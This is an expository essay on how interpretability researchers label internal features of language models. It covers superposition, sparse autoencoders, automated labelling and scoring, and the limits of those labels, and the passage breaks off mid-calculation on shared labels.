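# Attributing meaning to the internal features of language models, and whether parsimony limits it

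## What it means to say that a feature means something

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior by studying what happens inside it. In language models, much of this work consists of identifying features, which are single units or directions among the numbers the model computes, and giving each one a label in ordinary words, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "plural nouns" or "desperate". A label is a hypothesis about what the feature stands for, even though it looks like a plain description. The evidence for it ranges from a glance at a few sample texts to a long series of experiments.

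### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers that each change it. The last layer yields a probability for every token that might come next. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses 10,000 as a round figure for the length of this list in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model whose true dimensions are a trade secret. A list of 10,000 numbers is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is also a list of 10,000 numbers, which gives fixed proportions for raising or lowering the numbers in an activation. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products gives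 a single number, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

A neuron is a single position in the list, at a layer where the network processes each position separately. Neurons that stand for only one thing seem to be rare in language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

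The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) starts from a pigeonhole argument that if the properties outnumber the neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. Elhage's group observed superposition in a very small network that had to compress five input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each property was missing from 80 percent of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

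Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one property is present, a readout along a neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 instead of zero, and a readout along either of the two farther arrows gives about −0.81. Setting negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81, but the 0.31 remains as interference. A network can tolerate this interference as long as few properties occur together. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more properties with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition has been demonstrated in small networks but is still a working hypothesis for large ones, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

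### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

If meanings lie along directions that outnumber the neurons, someone has to find the directions. A common tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of the method. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_F$ and tries to rebuild each activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

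$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token, and it is zero for almost every feature. The vectors $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ and the constants $c_i$ are, like the directions, learned in training. In the version that Anthropic used in 2024, training minimises the average of

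$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and the constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Nothing in the formula refers to bridges, nouns or feelings. A person, or more often another language model, adds those labels afterwards. An SAE that does well on the formula has found an economical way to rebuild activations, but Lamsiyah and colleagues insist that it is a separate question whether its directions match anything the model itself uses.

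In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent of the 34 million features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

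Researchers also commonly use probes and steering. To build a probe, they first choose a property, then collect activations from inputs with and without it and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In steering, they add a direction to the model's activations, or hold a feature at a chosen strength, and see how the output changes.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known labelled feature came from the 34-million-feature dictionary in May 2024. Essentially all the texts that activated it most strongly referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that it responded more weakly to related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. They gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese,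 Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every language, this feature had the highest average strength of all 34 million.

Anthropic then held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the highest value it reached on ordinary data, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's public summary, the model would normally say it had no physical form when asked about it, but it now replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic also put a version with the feature amplified online for 24 hours. Asked how to spend ten dollars, this version suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had changed only the model's activations, without using a hidden prompt or retraining it.

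All this makes "Golden Gate Bridge" a natural label. It is less obvious what we claim when we use it, partly because of the word "feature".

### Vehicle and content

Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples of interpretability researchers using "feature" for two different things. An influential 2020 article by Olah and colleagues says "Features are connected by weights", which makes a feature a part of the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly uses the word in the other sense, as in "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", which is a property of a picture. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses both senses within a page, first for the "meaningful concepts" that a network represents with directions, and then for the units of the SAE.

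Philosophers of mind usually distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, and the content is the object, property, relation, or proposition it represents. The ink lines on a map are vehicles, and the coastline is their content. What a model represents and which part of the model represents it are therefore separate questions that may need separate methods. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle, never the property it represents.

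For the bridge feature the vehicle is settled: it is one direction in the middle layer of one model. The content is open. At least four candidates fit much of what Anthropic reported:

- the bridge itself, the steel structure in San Francisco;
- the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge";
- text about the bridge, a property of documents;
- an instruction to mention the bridge, addressed in effect to the later layers.

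The Greek and Korean sentences are evidence against the English phrase as the feature's meaning, and the photographs are evidence against any phrase. The photographs also count against "text about the bridge", but not against the broader "input about the bridge". That broader candidate is very hard to distinguish from the bridge itself, because the model receives nothing except input. The difference still matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's open questions whether language models represent facts about real things or only how words pattern with one another. The instruction fits the toll and the love-struck car at least as well as the bridge does, but it fits less well with the feature activating when the model is only reading about the bridge.

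Neuroscience has long had the same problem. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture, and that if correlation were enough for representation, it would represent all of these at once. Philosophers have developed competing theories of content to settle such cases.

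### Four claims a label can make

Even with the content fixed, a label can assert more or less. Take the bridge as the content. "This is the Golden Gate Bridge feature" could then mean any of the following, in rising order of commitment:

1. The feature correlates with the bridge: it tends to be active when the input concerns it.
2. The feature carries information about the bridge, and the model uses that information.
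3. The feature represents the bridge.
4. The feature is part of an attitude of the model's, such as believing or fearing something about the bridge.

The most permissive notion of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, which is common in machine learning, counts an internal state as representing anything it statistically depends on. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A successful probe shows that a model represents a property in this sense. If the probe is a simple linear classifier, it also shows that the information is in a form that a later layer could use, but not that a later layer does use it. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, separates three findings that a loose report would conflate: that a researcher can recover a location from a model's activations, that the model itself uses this information to tell locations apart, and that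 it uses spatial relations to work out routes.

Two features that both looked like "green" show the gap between the first claim and the second. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe them in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results. The texts that activated the two features most were alike, so someone who looked only at those texts would have given both the same label. Both features also raised the probability of green-related words. Both were active when the model had to name the colour of grass in one word, but suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other changed nothing. That other feature fed into features related to hexadecimal colour codes, and when the question was the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

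The third claim adds to the second that the feature plays the right kind of role in the system to count as a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) notes that philosophers require such a role, not just correlation or causal sensitivity, whereas engineers use "representation" for almost any internal encoding. In practice, one difference is that a representation can be wrong. For example, the bridge feature activates weakly for other San Francisco landmarks, and some of that activity may be error if the feature represents the bridge rather than merely correlating with it. Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for the weak activity, including that its strength tracks the model's confidence, that related things count as marginal cases, that overlapping directions interfere, that the SAE separates features imperfectly, and that the label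 is slightly off. Only some of these make the activity a mistake by the model, and choosing among them requires a view of what the feature is for.

Holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, in conversations where it would otherwise be inactive, proves that it can push the output toward the bridge. Finding out what the feature does at its ordinary strength, on ordinary text, requires other experiments. The steering results therefore support a weaker claim than Anthropic's conclusion that the features were probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise argue that a controlled edit supports a causal claim about the edit, but that explaining the unedited computation requires further evidence.

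The four claims are ordered by how much a speaker commits to in making them, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can represent an imagined scene without carrying information about anything present.

The fourth claim is the strongest, and most labels are too short to show whether the person using them is making it. Chalmers separates concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, and both from attitudes, such as believing a proposition or wanting it to be true. A concept on its own is not an assertion. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. He thinks we can attribute such attitudes to AI systems without first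 showing that they have minds. A thermostat's target temperature, for example, already works something like a desire, and its reading of the current temperature something like a belief.

SAE features, on his account, may be of any of these kinds. Features for Rwanda or the bridge look like concepts. One labelled as representing that some code is unsafe may correspond to a proposition, and one that encodes the model's own uncertainty would be closer to an attitude. Others may correspond to properties of the system itself. His example is a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters. A system, like a person, can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a disposition of the model rather than represent sycophancy. Templeton and colleagues similarly warned about their own deception features that knowing about lies, being capable of lying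 and actually lying are different things.

Anyone who labels a feature has to answer two questions. The first is what justifies attributing a particular content to the feature. Fitting the texts that activate it is not enough, since several contents can fit the same texts. A stricter standard, the explanatory-power criterion, allows a content only if it explains something about the model that a description without it does not. The second question is whether a content that has been justified can still be rejected because another is simpler. Among hypotheses that fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the one that posits less or is shorter to state. But if "the bridge" and "input about the bridge" fit every experiment equally well, it is not obvious which is simpler, or that being simpler would make it what the feature means.

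## How features get their default labels

A dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have another language model do it. The phrase the model writes for a feature becomes that feature's default interpretation. Other researchers see this phrase when they look the feature up, and it is meant to save them from reading the texts it was based on.

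### From sample texts to a phrase

Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record how active the feature is on each token. They show the passages where it was most active to a person or a language model (the "explainer") and ask for the common theme in a few words. Then they score this label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other passages. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the explainer also gets passages with low activity and has to identify how the two groups differ.

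Automated labeling goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to label single neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, and a second instance used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activity on each token of further texts. The explanation was scored on how well these guesses matched the neuron's actual activity. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

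The low scores were partly due to polysemantic neurons. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that a short phrase could describe well, and these had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline for labeling the many candidate directions that SAEs supply. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Labels based only on excerpts with the strongest activity were concise and specific but missed much of the weaker activity, while labels based on excerpts from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

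Most outsiders see these labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where anyone can search more than 50 million features and other directions by the text of their labels. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced the labelling method that some of the site's tools now use by default. The explainer gets 24 tokens around each peak in the feature's activity, the token at the peak, and a list of the tokens that came straight after the peaks. It also gets the feature's ten "top logits", which are the tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises most. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

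A feature's label depends a good deal on which model writes it. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one neuron of GPT-2 Small, both generated by the same method. GPT-4 Turbo's label is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's combines mentions of a particular basketball player with runs of repeated numerals. Both labels are marked "No Scores".

### Scoring a label

To score a label, researchers give it to another language model, the scorer, which has to predict the feature's activity from the label alone. They commonly use three versions of this test:

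- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and judges for each one whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages in which some tokens carry marks, and judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active.
- In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts a strength for every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

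An invented example shows how detection works. Suppose a feature has the label "travel", and the scorer reads 100 passages on which the feature is active and 100 on which it is not. It answers "active" for 78 of the first group and for 12 of the second, so it is right about 78 active and 88 inactive passages:

$$\text{detection score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{78}{100} + \frac{88}{100}\right) = 0.83$$

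Guessing would give 0.5. Some researchers instead report the probability that the scorer rates a random active passage above a random inactive one. That probability is also 0.83 if the scorer answers only yes or no and ties count as half.

The choice of test passages can change this number a lot. Paulo and colleagues took ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's range of strengths. Suppose the scorer in the example recognised all ten of the strongest passages but only five of the ten weakest. A researcher who tested the label only on the strongest tenth would then report (1.00 + 0.88)/2 = 0.94.

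Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also hides how rarely features activate. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE feature is active on fewer than one passage in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million ordinary passages would contain 100 active ones. The scorer would find 78 of these and wrongly select about 120,000 others, so only about one in 1,500 of the passages it selected would activate the feature. A label can therefore get a respectable detection score even if the feature is inactive on almost every passage the label fits.

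Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might be active on the word "the" only in legal documents but have the label "the word 'the'". The scorer would do well at fuzzing, because it could tell which marks were on the right word, but it would fail at detection, because nearly every passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

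Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change details that should not matter. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, and treated a share below 0.5 as poor. For detection scores, this share was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other when they reworded the labels, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they only drew a new random sample of passages. Average scores stayed fairly steady between draws, but the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when they reworded the labels, with shares of 0.24 and 0.27. This is compatible with fuzzing's good agreement with human raters, which Paulo and colleagues measured under one fixed set-up. These results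 make one published score weak evidence about an individual feature.

Scoring a label also takes more tokens than writing one. Paulo and colleagues put a detection score over 100 passages at about 17,000 input tokens, while the excerpts used to write a label total about 1,300.

### Inputs, outputs and what lies between

A label that predicts where a feature is active may not describe what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences.

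Researchers distinguish input features, best described by the text the model has just read, from output features, best described by what the model is about to write. Paulo and colleagues found an output feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its activity has no simple description in terms of the input, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. For such cases they proposed an intervention score, which measures how much easier it is for the scorer to predict the label from text the model writes while being steered with the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that look meaningless when judged by their inputs may have a clear description in terms of their effect on the output.

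Lin's method has a label format for output features, "say" followed by a token or pattern. An older method had labelled one feature of Gemma 2 2B "citation numbers". In the sample, the token after each of the feature's peaks was "8", so Lin's method relabelled it "say 8". Lin notes that the feature's top logits had nothing to do with the number 8. The label therefore rests on what tends to come next in the text, without direct evidence that the feature makes "8" more likely. The feature might do so through later layers, but that would need a separate test. Another feature's top logits were all cities and its label became "cities", which a reader could easily mistake for a description of the input.

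Researchers used all these kinds of label in a well-known example from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". To find out whether it had memorised the answer or first worked out that the state was Texas, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on this prompt. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Its central tool is a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses rarely active features to reproduce what certain blocks of the network compute. The graph links the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the final answer, with extra nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

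The researchers then labelled the features in the graph. One feature peaked on the word "Dallas", so they labelled it after that word. The words after another feature's peaks were always capital cities, so they labelled it "say a capital". A third was active in passages about states, which they could see only by reading the text on both sides of each peak. Neither the last word the model read nor the next word it wrote describes such features well. They typically lie in the middle of a graph, and Lindsey and colleagues call them abstract. Some features remained unlabelled.

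Next they merged features by hand, grouping several Texas-related features into one "supernode" labeled "Texas" and others into one labeled "say Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "say Austin". This looks like two-step reasoning, and the researchers then tested it by switching groups of features on and off.

The word "Texas" does not occur in the prompt. The researchers took the label from other texts, assuming that the features mean the same thing here. By merging the Texas features, they also assumed that the differences between them do not matter for this answer. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they are judgments, and making them takes time. According to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse a single prompt.

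### What a default label takes for granted

Anyone who accepts a default label at face value also accepts five assumptions, which labelling and scoring test only in part:

1. The feature has a content at all. An explainer that gets a request for a common theme will usually supply one, whether or not there is anything to find. Paulo and colleagues rely on low scores to expose these cases.
2. It has only one content. Peng and colleagues define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A request for one theme presupposes that the feature is of this kind.
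3. Strong activations reveal the content. If the explainer sees only the strongest passages, it never learns about cases like the bridge feature's weak response to other San Francisco landmarks.
4. A short English phrase can express it. OpenAI warned in 2023 that neurons might represent concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. Even for an ordinary concept, the permitted length affects the claim. Neuronpedia gives one feature of Llama 3.1 8B the label "sentences that explain the purpose of a document", and a longer one that also takes in tutorials and transitions between sections.
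5. The phrase names a thing in the world and not a pattern of text.

A style rule can introduce the last assumption. Lin wanted labels short enough to read at a glance, so he told the explainer to leave out padding. His example of padding is "tokens related to the word 'story'", for a feature that always peaks on the word "story". But shortened to "story", the label reads like a claim about stories rather than about the word. Someone who sees only the short label cannot tell whether the explainer had evidence for the broader claim.

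### The argument against the strong feature hypothesis

The first four assumptions would be safer if networks really consisted of features with one simple meaning each. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argued that they probably do not. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. He separates three claims:

- The weak linear representation hypothesis: networks represent some or many of the properties they use as directions in activation space.
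- The strong linear representation hypothesis: they represent all, or the vast majority, of those properties in this way.
- Monosemanticity: each such direction stands for something that a person can understand in isolation.

The strong feature hypothesis combines the second and third claims. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled features would describe a model completely. Smith thinks the weak hypothesis is well supported, but that no number of successful examples establishes the strong one. He suspects that few researchers would defend the strong hypothesis outright, although some research plans, such as making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one, depend on it.

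His case against monosemanticity begins with the idea of a simple concept. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, and nothing determines whether a network should have one feature for dogs or one for each breed. A larger dictionary doesn't resolve this. If a model represents coloured shapes by combining three colours with three shapes, six features would describe it, but a large enough SAE might learn nine, one for each combination. In the extreme case, it could learn one for every piece of data. Even if each of these features got a sensible label, the full set would still misdescribe how the model works.

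A feature might also have a clear function but no meaning in terms of input or output. Smith's example is the counter in a program loop, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program. And a feature's role may change with context. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something more specific, so the default procedure would have missed their role in sentences with relative clauses.

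Smith argues against the strong linear hypothesis using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program might store the rule for moving a knight in an identifiable place, or it might move knights correctly through many small mechanisms, none of which represents the rule. Some knowledge must be tacit, because a system that had to consult a stored rule before doing anything would need another rule for consulting it. Similarly, saying that a model has an Arabic feature only begins to explain how it recognises Arabic. A feature that responds to Arabic letters and one that also responds to grammar could have the same label.

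In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that current methods cannot show whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true with features that people don't understand. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that does not break down into single directions would count against the hypothesis, and he cited work that had already found representations needing more than one dimension. Another reader defended directions on theoretical grounds, arguing that when a network has to make a yes-or-no decision, there is a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. This is a reason to expect many linear features, but not to expect every feature to be linear. A third reader compared features to quasiparticles, which physicists use because they make complex systems easier to describe. Smith thought the philosophy of mind and language was closer to the problem.

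In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He now considered one objection fatal to any version of it that includes monosemanticity: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

This objection works against anyone who offers a label as an explanation of understanding. It is weaker against the modest claim that a feature carries information about Arabic text and that later layers use it. Smith did not think his arguments invalidated existing results, and he agreed that researchers can find explicit representations of many interesting things. But his arguments do show that a general theory of features cannot justify a particular label. Researchers would have to examine the Arabic feature itself to establish whether it has exactly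 one content.

### Why researchers start from a default anyway

Without automatic labels, most features would have no interpretation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, versus about $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human-written labels.

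The labels are hypotheses that take little effort to produce, and they are most useful to someone who does not yet know what to look for. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on this basis. When researchers already have a concept in mind, simpler methods often detect it or steer with it better, but a labelled dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody thought to test. For example, in a set of speeches from the US Congress, one feature's label described criticism of Congress for inaction. A researcher can check the speeches directly to see whether such criticism predicts a speaker's party, and the result will hold even if the label describes the feature badly.

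The default is less safe when the claim is about the model itself. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) found high error rates even among the most confident of OpenAI's neuron labels. A follow-up experiment can correct a wrong label on a feature that someone has chosen to study, but not on one that was passed over because its label seemed irrelevant. If a search for "deception" among millions of labels finds nothing, the model may have no such feature, or it may have one that is labeled as something else.

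## Testing whether a label fits its feature

A label can fail to fit its feature in two ways. The feature may be active on text that the label does not describe, as when a "deception" feature also activates on legal disclaimers. It may also be inactive on text that the label does describe, as when a "deception" feature activates only on lies told in court.

A single detection score does not distinguish the two, and common practice makes both easy to miss. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, followed the usual design, writing each label from the ten sentences that activated the feature most and testing it on ten inactive sentences drawn at random. The explainer therefore never gets examples of weak activity, and the scorer rarely gets an inactive sentence that resembles an active one.

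### Activity the label leaves out

A feature's weak activity is usually harder to interpret than its strong activity. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, measured the difference with an odd-one-out test that they took themselves. They looked at five short excerpts, four of which activated a feature at about the same strength, and had to pick the one that did not. Across 105 features of a small model, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Their accuracy was 78 percent when the four excerpts came from the top of the feature's activation range. It was lowest on the weakest excerpts but still well above chance, so weak activity is not just noise.

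In a second version of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature, and the odd one out differed only in strength. If a feature simply marked whether one thing was present, strong and weak excerpts would look alike, and picking the odd one out would be guesswork. When one of the weakest excerpts was placed among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot be both all-or-nothing and about a single thing. The labels could still be right if the features stand for things that come in degrees, like how angry a text is. But then a strong excerpt should stand out just as clearly among weak ones, and the model picked it out only about 13 percent of the time.

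Yes-or-no scoring cannot test a claim about degree. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows this with 80 artificial features whose correct labels were known in advance. Each correct label was paired with an incorrect one that matched it on which scenes activated the feature but reversed which of two scenes activated it more strongly. After credit for ties, a scorer that took strength into account ranked the correct label higher about 42 percentage points more often than yes-or-no detection did.

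A label may also accurately describe the passages where a feature is active but miss why it is active there. Researchers have looked for "reasoning" features by selecting those whose activity differs most between worked-out solutions and ordinary text. Worked-out solutions contain more reasoning, but they also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 100 leading candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset by inserting a few of each candidate's most activating tokens into text that involved no reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates, depending on the combination.

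For the remaining candidates they examined, a language model wrote counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but activated the feature, such as a complaint beginning "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". Others paraphrased reasoning without changing its meaning but did not activate the feature. None of the features passed every test.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this from SAEs. Suppose the activation on a reasoning passage is the sum of two parts, each of length 1. One part comes from a recurring word, such as "therefore", and lies along a single direction. The other comes from the reasoning itself and is spread over 100 directions, because reasoning takes so many forms, with a typical component of 0.1 along each. In their simplified model of an SAE, the penalty that keeps features sparse subtracts a fixed amount from the size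 of every component and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the word's part keeps a length of 0.7, while their theorem implies that the reasoning part keeps less than 0.3 percent of its squared length.

If this is right, the absence of a reasoning feature is a property of the dictionary, and the model may still represent reasoning in a way that no single SAE feature captures. The definition was also deliberately strict. It required a feature to respond to reasoning in general, whatever the wording, so a feature for one narrow kind of inference would have failed. The experiment still undermines the label "reasoning" for the features that had seemed to fit it.

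### Text the label covers but the feature misses

Over-broad labels are the more common complaint. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on the name "Tom", but only after "Hello". An explainer might label it "the name Tom". If the scorer is given 50 passages with an active "Hello Tom" and 50 random inactive passages that don't mention a Tom, it classifies all 100 correctly. If the random passages are replaced with 50 that mention Tom without the greeting, the scorer marks all 100 as active and gets half of them wrong. The detection score drops from 1.0 to 0.5, though the feature and the label haven't changed.

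In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tested labels on sentences that do not activate the feature but are similar to sentences that do. They found that these sentences falsify labels more effectively than the inactive sentences usually used. They also improved the labels by splitting each one into components and refining it over several rounds.

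Researchers can choose close negatives in more than one way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages that leave the feature inactive but activate another feature with a similar direction. It also has two language models write labels and test each other's, so that neither tests its own. A label could pass with one sort of close negative and fail with another, because passages with similar wording may not activate features with similar directions.

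The paper with the "Hello Tom" example includes an informal check of how often labels are too broad. Language models turned a subset of the paper's labels into exact search patterns. About half the patterns matched their feature's activity almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check only works for labels that a search pattern can express, so it is probably weak evidence about abstract ones.

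Researchers can also test a label by writing new text that fits it and checking whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. Another feature had an automatic label about third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers chose both cases to showcase their own labelling method, so these examples don't show how common such failures are.

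When text written from a label fails to activate the feature, the label may be too broad, or the feature may fail to respond to some text of the kind that usually activates it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these possibilities in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving the label out. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a feature and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. For a feature that responds to "watermelon", the new texts might describe a watermelon-eating contest or a sorbet recipe. The share of new texts that activate the feature is its sensitivity. In early trials they also included the automatically generated label in the prompt, which made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

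They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on the standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts were at fault, human raters compared 62 of the failures with the original excerpts, without knowing which were which. The raters called 79 percent of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of excerpts that had activated the feature.

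About 6 percent of the features with good labels missed at least half of the texts they should have responded to. This figure comes from a favourable sample, because Tian and colleagues could only test features that were active fairly often and still responded when the surrounding text was cut short, which excluded 79 percent of this dictionary. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of missed texts is absorption, where a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a narrower one such as "algebra" is active instead.

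The difference matters most to someone who wants to draw conclusions from a feature being inactive. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If the feature has gaps, studying it shows how the model handles only some harmful requests, and its inactivity on a new request is weak evidence that the request is harmless. Rewriting the label can't fix this, though it can make clear that the feature covers only an irregular subset of harmful requests.

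### When many features share a label

A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, all labelled by human experts. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The experts gave the most common label, "plural nouns", to 101 features across 18 layers.

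McCann measures the loss in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one feature among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, someone who has read the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. Averaged over all $N$ features, the label supplies

$$\log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65 \text{ bits},$$

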